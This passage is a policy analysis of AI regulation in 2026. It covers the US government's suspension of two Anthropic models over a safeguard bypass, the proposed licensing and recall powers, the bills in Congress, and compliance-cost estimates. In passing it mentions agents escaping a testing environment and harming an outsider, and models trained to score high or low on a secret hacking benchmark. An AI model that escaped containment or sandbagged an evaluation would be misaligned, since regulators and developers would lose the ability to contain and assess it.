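The summer's incidents have already changed policy in California. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On 18 November, his administration recommended state-written safety standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

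The evidence supports some of these proposals better than others. The gap in SB 53 is a clear reason for wider reporting, and even OpenAI, which lobbied against the law in 2025, has asked California to require monitoring of models during development. Standards for testing environments have strong support because agents escaped from one and harmed an outsider. A shutdown order would have done little in July unless the state had learned of the attack while it was happening. The case for a cap on self-improvement relies mostly on forecasts. An escape from a testing environment shows that a developer cannot reliably contain a model, but it is little evidence of how fast AI could improve itself.

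*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, similarly treats the law as a first step. It points out that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented concerns, and recommends stronger evaluation and fuller reporting. Some of its contributors now have a direct stake in the subject. One has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

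Some findings would justify going further and requiring a licence for certain models. The clearest would be independent tests repeatedly showing that developers had understated a dangerous ability before release, since published reports would then be a poor substitute for an official's approval. A serious attack would also count if a new model gave criminals help they could not have got elsewhere and restricting its release could have prevented or delayed the attack. If developers kept breaking their own safety plans, the first remedy should be compulsory audits and larger fines, followed by a licence if those failed.

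Other findings would justify looser rules. Several generations of models with strong hacking skills might be widely used without an increase in damage from cyberattacks, because defenders used them too. Controlled trials might show that a model adds little to what a determined person can do with a search engine and ordinary software. Regulators might find that models just above a compute threshold are almost never involved in serious incidents, in which case they should raise the threshold. A shortage of reports would not be enough unless someone had confirmed that developers could detect incidents and were reporting them.

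Legislators could write such conditions into law in advance, for example by requiring outside audits once a developer reports more than ten escapes in a year. But a trigger based on the developer's own count would reward a company for looking less carefully. A trigger based on what independent inspectors find would be safer. California has begun to prepare for this with two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems and a public registry of AI auditors.

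## The power to stop a release in the United States

California's administration wants the power to issue emergency shutdown orders. In June 2026 the federal government issued something very close to one, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. For the rest of the summer, developers needed approval even though there was no licensing statute. Supporters and opponents of licensing both cite these events as evidence.

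### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot impose duties on private companies unless a statute allows it, and this order cites none.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to prepare the classified benchmark of hacking ability and a framework through which developers could volunteer any "covered frontier model" for government inspection. The director of the National Security Agency would give that designation to models above the benchmark's threshold. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

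The order's text refers to an inspection period of 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. News reports usually described the period as up to 30 days before public release, but the order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners first. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model might never be released beyond them, and that the order does not define who can be a partner. It also mentions press reports that officials had first planned a period of 90 days and cut it to 30 to reassure the industry.

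In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that major developers might decline to join the voluntary scheme, that its definition might cover too few models, and that its review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. By then, the government had already used a much stronger power.

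### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total before the launch helping the company look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

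Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

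The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. But Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

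The government said little in public to defend the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

On 26 June the department again allowed access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day, after 19 days without public access. The White House seems to have wanted a short interruption from the start. Its AI adviser,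 David Sacks, said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

The government obtained concessions in exchange. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, and set aside computing power for government research. It also added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. A licensing authority might have imposed similar conditions, but Anthropic negotiated these while its two newest models were off the market and without a published standard for how much would be enough.

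### Export law as a recall power

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

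Both grounds were open to challenge. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Fable's customers also do not receive the weights. They send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

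The letter covered all foreigners, although the military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That worry is a reason to keep the models from certain buyers, but a poor reason to keep them from, for example, a Canadian programmer. UK AISI also lost access while it was evaluating the models.

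On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for an explanation. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return. A licensing statute would normally specify in advance who makes that decision.

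Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. The government therefore needed fewer officials to take a model away from all its users than it normally needs to decide on a single export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, has developers in Canada who lost access to the models. It sued the United States on 23 June and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control law and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic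 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on whether the department had the power it claimed, so the department could use the same argument against another developer. The 2018 Act will also make the next challenge harder, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually rely on when they ask a court to overturn an agency's decision. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but would find it harder to win by showing only that the decision was poorly reasoned.

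### Whether the shutdown hurt defenders most

Forty-two security leaders, from companies including Sophos, Adobe and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the department to lift the controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that attackers could use other models with comparable abilities, and that Chinese models with public weights were only months behind the best American ones. They said the shutdown only took the best tools from defenders, and called it a "unilateral disarmament" of Western cyber defence.

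The argument has a weak point. If other models are about as good as Mythos 5, defenders could have used them instead, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. If Mythos 5 is much better, defenders lost more, but the government also had a better reason to worry about who could use it.

Considering the two versions separately makes the letter more persuasive. Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic said the technique gave people nothing they could not get elsewhere. Only vetted defenders had Mythos 5, the stronger tool for security work, so restricting it because of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards did little to stop criminals. The department apparently came to see the difference, since it restored Mythos 5 to some defenders four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

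The size of the loss is harder to judge. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Finding so many flaws is useful, but it also creates a lot of repair work. A two-week pause in finding new flaws may have done less harm than the letter implies if programmers were still working through thousands of known ones, but a longer shutdown would have been much worse.

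Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the controls would harm defence without impeding attackers. The signatories disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but agreed that any controls should follow from scientific evaluation and a transparent, democratic process.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company did this at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved a wider launch in early July. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work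 tool* (2026).

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the phased release, saying in its announcement that tests could not capture every way people might use the model. But Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The government's request, rather than OpenAI's own caution, seems to have determined the timing.

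The government did not have to order anything, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He said the bureau could use them if companies did not follow the pathway in the June order. The agencies had until 1 August to design that pathway, so Anthropic probably could not have followed it in June.

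On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the Trump administration's AI framework was ready but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than two months later the administration still had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for UK AISI because its tests depend on such sharing.

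Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. The government now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early, and decides when the public may have them. A company may still refuse in theory, but it would risk the treatment that Anthropic received.

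Conner accepts that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that nobody outside the process can tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one. For example, officials could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the same status to the Democrats before an election. They could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

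These examples are hypothetical, but the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September. That ruling concerned what the government may buy, so it does not settle whether Commerce acted properly in June. The dispute makes published criteria more valuable, because even a justified restriction on Anthropic could look like retaliation.

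Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, took a similar view. He complained that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan without such rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). Smith thought the government was right to act on the concern about Fable but had used the wrong tool.

Officials have a good reason to keep some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the questions in a hacking benchmark could train its model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But these risks do not justify hiding the procedure, because officials can tell a company who will decide, how long the decision may take and how to appeal without revealing the test questions.

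### The September accord and Trump's position

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Some companies were already doing some of these things.

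Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility of making the promises law later.

The accord resembles a management-based rule without a regulator. An outside auditor could uncover problems that a company's own staff had missed, but the auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody outside the company gains any power to stop a release. The board can stop one, and companies sometimes do. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. The accord relies on companies to make the same choice when a competitor is about to launch.

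Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned trusting self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Trump has generally opposed binding rules. The June order says that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On the day of the accord, the president promised never to stifle AI's growth, rejected calls for guardrails, and described a race with China in which there would be no second place. Trump softened a little in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But about two weeks later, Trump told foreign leaders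 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

These statements can be reconciled with the shutdown, because a president who opposes general rules can still want the freedom to intervene in particular cases. But case-by-case intervention may be worse for developers than a strict law, because they can read a law before deciding what to build.

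### Two lessons from the same summer

Opponents of licensing see the summer's events as a warning. Officials acted against a product with hundreds of millions of users three days after its launch, because of a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. They did not publish their evidence, and a competitor's launch slowed soon afterwards. Opponents argue that if officials use an uncertain legal power this way, a clear one would only encourage them.

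Just Security's article adds that the largest developers may not mind, because they can negotiate directly with the White House, become "trusted partners" and let the government's approval protect them from smaller rivals. It predicts that making the process compulsory would strengthen their position. The later shutdown of Anthropic's models suggests that a large developer can also lose from such a relationship with the government.

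Supporters of licensing reply that the trouble arose because there was no statute. Without one, the government had no published threshold, no duty to show its evidence and no deadline. Anthropic, the company that suffered most, reached the same conclusion in its statement on the day of the shutdown, which said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

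The supporters are right about these defects, and a good statute could fix them, but the department did act under a statute. The 2018 Act has a process for identifying emerging technologies, and the department decided it could act without an interagency review. A new licensing law would not prevent a repeat if officials could still send an export control letter whenever the new procedure seemed too slow. Conner's proposal deals with this by requiring disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses.

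The episode is mainly evidence about the power to recall a model, and has less to do with approval before release than both sides suggest. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic would probably have received a licence if one had been required. The dispute began when somebody found a weakness after the launch. A government might want the power to recall a model even if it never required a licence. A country that relied on outcome-based rules would have to decide whether officials could order a shutdown before anyone had been harmed.

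Opponents are also right that officials will tend to order shutdowns on weak evidence. An official who leaves a dangerous model online may take the blame for an attack, while the losses from an unnecessary shutdown are spread across many users. A statute can require officials to justify a shutdown quickly, but it cannot remove this incentive.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted any of the main proposals by early December 2026. They differ most in whether they would let officials inspect a model, test it or stop its release.

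| Proposal | Main power | What it would have changed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing | Officials would have had test results, but no power to refuse the release because of them |
| Great American AI Act | Rules on transparency and assessment, with security testing | More evidence might have been available before the dispute |
| Bill for 45-day access | A longer look at new models | Little, since the government had already tested the safeguards |
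| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on remote use | The department's letter would have had a firmer legal basis |
| Senate draft | A duty of care and a power to block releases | Officials could have acted, and Anthropic could have challenged them in court |

The first is the testing bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service described it in July. Opponents have blocked the bill for 45-day access.

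Conner describes two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the summer's problems. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised proposal in November, and the SAFE AI Act is still an outline.

Access and testing are the easiest powers to defend because they produce evidence and leave the decision to release with the developer. But if the tests show something alarming, officials need another power to act on it. Without one, they would probably turn to export controls again, and the Remote Access Security Act would make that easier. If passed by itself, the act would repair the legal basis for a letter like the one in June but would not require officials to explain such a letter any better.

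The Senate draft comes closest to the combination that economists such as Shavell recommend, because its blocking power would apply before harm occurs and its duty of care afterward. A right to go to court improves on the June procedure, but it helps little if the case takes months. Legion sued 11 days after the shutdown, and the controls ended a week later without a ruling.

Congress could borrow a rule from the federal courts. When a judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees. If the same limit had applied to the letter of 12 June, the department would have had to put its evidence before a judge by 26 June or let Fable 5 return. Officials could still act within hours if they learned of an attack in progress.

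A judge would also need a standard for how serious a bypass is, and Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the weakness behind the shutdown would score very low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same things.

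These are sensible questions for a court, but the regulated companies should not write the final version. They have an interest in a high threshold, and each can argue that its model adds little because a competitor's is just as dangerous. If that argument worked for every developer, the government could not restrict any of them. A statute should therefore let officials consider whether several models together have raised the risk, and act against all of them at once.

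### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for the federal government. A president cannot preempt state law alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the White House had to look for other methods.

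Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, put indirect pressure on the states. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband funding. The order also directed the president's advisers to propose a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states. It did not repeal any state laws, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

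The effect of a federal bill depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days as a minimum, California could keep its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but it would lose that deadline if 15 days were the only permitted rule. Developers can reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules, but removing the state laws before Congress agrees on a strong federal one would remove most of the incident reporting the country now has.

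Preemption can also block lawsuits, so it matters to the choice between licensing and liability. In American medical law, its effect has depended on the type of product and how it reached the market. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not bring most state-law claims over the safety of a device that had received premarket approval from the FDA. The medical device statute forbids states to add their own requirements, and the Court counted the duties in such lawsuits as requirements. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that reached the market through the easier 510(k) route. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug, because Congress had not included a similar preemption clause for prescription drugs.

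A federal licence for AI could have any of these results. In the hospital chain example, the hospitals might be unable to sue the developer because the government had approved the model. The public would then depend entirely on the quality of pre-release tests, the weakest part of licensing. Congress can avoid this with a savings clause, a sentence in the statute preserving lawsuits under state law. Anyone who wants both a licence and liability has reason to check a bill for this clause before supporting it, because omitting it could harm victims more than a weak testing programme would.

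### What may change in January

Republicans have controlled both chambers of Congress since January 2025 and will do so until January 2027, when the members elected in November take their seats. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The change is unlikely to produce a licensing law quickly. Trump could veto one, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber. But the parties are less divided over the summer's events than over most subjects. Republicans and Democrats signed the letter to Lutnick together. At the July hearing, Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A narrow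 bill on deadlines, evidence and appeals therefore has a better chance than a full licensing system.

A new majority in even one chamber could do some things without the president's agreement. It could hold the hearings Conner asked for, or subpoena the secret framework and the evidence behind the June letter. The export control bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and members could refuse the increase until the bureau publishes the rules for stopping a model.

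## What compliance costs

The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 involved hardly any paperwork, but programmers around the world lost a tool they had just started to use. Most published estimates of what AI rules cost mainly count staff time, so they would not have included that loss.

### Four kinds of cost

Paperwork is the easiest cost to estimate. A company needs people to write safety plans, keep records and answer officials' questions, and an economist can multiply their hours by their wages.

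Testing can cost much more if a regulator wants convincing results. Suppose a model attempts 50 hacking tasks ten times each, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the computing costs up to $500,000. A limit of 10 million tokens reduces that to $50,000. However, UK AISI's experiment with these two budgets suggests that the cheaper test would understate what the model can do.

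Delay is even more expensive for a large developer. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise its sales by 10 per cent, each day of waiting for a licence would cost about $18 million in revenue, and a 90-day wait would cost nearly $1.7 billion. Society would lose less, since some customers would use an older model or buy from a competitor. A start-up with no sales yet that spends $2 million a month on salaries and computing would use up $6 million of its investors' money during a three-month wait.

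Finally, a founder who expects a long wait or an expensive lawsuit may drop a product and work on something else, and officials won't hear about it.

| Cost | Licensing | Management-based rules | Outcome-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and staff | Applications, then regular reports | Plans, records and reports | Little until a dispute, then a lot |
| Testing | As much as the regulator demands | Mostly the firm's choice | As much as the firm thinks a court would expect |
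| Delay | Each new model may have to wait | Little | Usually none before release |
| Products never built | Those whose makers cannot afford to wait | Probably few | Those with risks that nobody can predict or insure |

If a model does $100 million of harm and a court makes the developer pay, the rule moves an existing loss from the victims to the developer. The cost of the rule is the expense of moving the money, not the damages themselves. Based on the estimates of lawsuit costs that Shavell cites, that expense would be at least another $100 million. Similarly, if an insurer expects to pay out $200 million a year and charges $260 million, only the extra $60 million is a cost of insuring.

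Uncertainty about the law also adds to the cost of compliance. No court has settled how much testing a reasonable AI developer would do, so a cautious company may spend too much on testing or withhold a useful product, while a reckless one risks being held liable.

Like licensing, outcome-based rules can keep products off the market, because suppliers may withdraw rather than risk liability. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants and faced a sudden rise in liability risk around 1990. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, although the suppliers kept inventing new plastics. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so they had little reason to keep serving that market. An AI developer that earns very little from medical start-ups might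 likewise stop serving them.

### The 31-billion-euro figure

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act come from one study, which the European Commission paid for while preparing the law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks that a high-risk system would require. They took the time for each task from the German government's standard tables and valued most of that time at €32 an hour. For their typical product, which cost €170,000 to develop, complying with the five main requirements would add €29,277, or about 17 per cent, and certification by an outside body would add roughly €16,800 to €23,000.

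The estimated total compliance cost for Europe was about €1.45 billion for 2025, half of it for certification. This assumes that 10 per cent of AI products would count as high-risk. Excluding work that companies would do without a law reduced the estimate by about 36 per cent.

Three months later, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) made headlines with a much larger estimate. It put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. The Center for Data Innovation, which published the paper, is a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose funders include technology companies. The center estimated that the yearly cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025.

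CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, argued in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all European spending on AI, when most of the Act's requirements cover only high-risk systems. Applying the study's own assumptions to Mueller's figure brings it very close to the study's total, which supports this explanation.

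| Step, for 2025 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment, as in Mueller's figure | €10.9 billion |
| Count only the 10% that is high-risk | €1.1 billion |
| Subtract work that firms would do anyway | €0.7 billion |
| Add certification | €1.4 billion |

Mueller defended the estimate in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that it included the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller was right that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". The Center's report classed about 35 per cent of the economy as high-risk by counting whole sectors, such as education. But the Act covers particular uses, such as software that grades students or decides whom to admit. Even if 35 per cent were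 right, the study's method would give about €5 billion a year, less than half of Mueller's figure.

The €31 billion is therefore a poor estimate of what the Act costs, but the study's own figure is probably too low. Experts at one of its workshops said €32 an hour was not representative of AI specialists' pay, and doubling that rate would add about €11,000 to the cost of each product. The study also excludes outside lawyers and consultants. It describes companies' wait for certification as a major cost but does not estimate it.

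The most disputed estimates are those for small firms. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and have a first product assessed, then €71,400 a year. These figures came mainly from one expert at Philips who knew the rules for medical software, and six of the 11 people who gave feedback at a workshop found them the most realistic. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, used a rounded total of €400,000 to argue that the Act would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profit by 40 per cent. This calculation assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent.

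The 40 per cent applies only to the first year, at the top of the range, for a firm that starts with no system. In later years the cost would be about 7 per cent of the same profit. But €10 million is the highest turnover at which a company still counts as "small" under EU rules, so it is a strange choice for an average. A typical firm would be smaller, and if it made a high-risk product, its burden could be heavier than Voss calculated.

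The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The 2021 study's upper estimate of compliance costs was also €3.3 billion, but that was for the whole world, and its figure for Europe was €0.7 billion. Nobody has yet observed the full cost of the high-risk rules, because the first of them will not apply until December 2027.

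### What the Digital Omnibus saves

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year. More than half of that saving comes from a guess about training costs. The Act required companies to make sure that their staff understood the AI they used, and the proposal replaced this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. Commission staff assumed that the old rule made 222,750 companies spend an average of €1,000 each on training they would not otherwise have provided, for a total of €222.75 million. If the true average is €500, the total saving falls by at least a quarter.

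Most of the rest, €68 million to €204 million, comes from postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready. The Commission surveyed companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI and concluded that costs would rise by an average of 34 per cent without standards. It seems to have reached this figure by counting the 40 per cent of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. The respondents who gave a figure expected an average increase of about 57 per cent. But companies that want a postponement have a reason to give high answers, and the survey's percentages are consistent with as few as 15 respondents. The saving should end once the standards exist, although the Commission lists it as recurring.

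The same document repeats the Commission's original estimate that providers of high-risk systems would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. This is less than half the €1.45 billion in the study the Commission had paid for.

The estimate leaves out what people lose if protection against unfair hiring or lending software arrives 16 months later. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the amendments were too technical for an impact assessment to compare meaningful alternatives. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that other effects could outweigh them. The criticism is fair, because repealing any rule looks worthwhile if a government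 counts only what companies save.

### Estimates for frontier developers

Official estimates for the frontier laws mostly cover the government's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates that the state's Justice Department would need about $2 million a year and eight staff, but gives no figure for companies. The estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and incident reports to the attorney general.

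The 2021 study for the Commission does not estimate the cost of complying with the EU's code of practice, because the Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models at the time. The Commission's estimates for the Digital Omnibus do not include that cost either.

The nearest federal estimate is for a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024. The rule would have required developers of the most powerful models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups told the department the estimate was far too low. The article was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.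 The chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At 333 hours, the lower figure works out to more than $1,700 an hour.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for the same rule. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart admits that such numbers are not definitive, and the highest being about four times the lowest is a good reason to be careful with them. Official estimates can also be wrong. American auditors who reviewed 200 government paperwork estimates in 2018 found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

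*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) uses the same method to estimate the burden of New York's RAISE Act. Chatbots given an earlier version of the bill estimated that a developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart presents this as a warning, but at $100 an hour, roughly the wage California's economists used for lawyers, the highest first-year estimate comes to $281,000. That is less than 0.06 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the stricter duties. With outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour, it would be about half a per cent.

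These figures cover the work of writing and reporting, but a developer also has to keep the promises in its safety plan. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service could cost far more than describing how to do it. Only spending that the developer would not have made anyway is a cost of the law, and companies have a reason to be vague about how much that is. They may say they already take every precaution if they want to look responsible, or blame the law for the expense if they want it repealed.

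The laws impose no direct cost on most AI start-ups. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They may pay slightly more for access to a model if its developer passes on its compliance costs.

### Differing state laws

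The number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures is a poor measure of compliance costs, because most bills fail. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 in 2025, a figure that supporters of federal preemption often cite. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted that year, and few of them related to frontier models.

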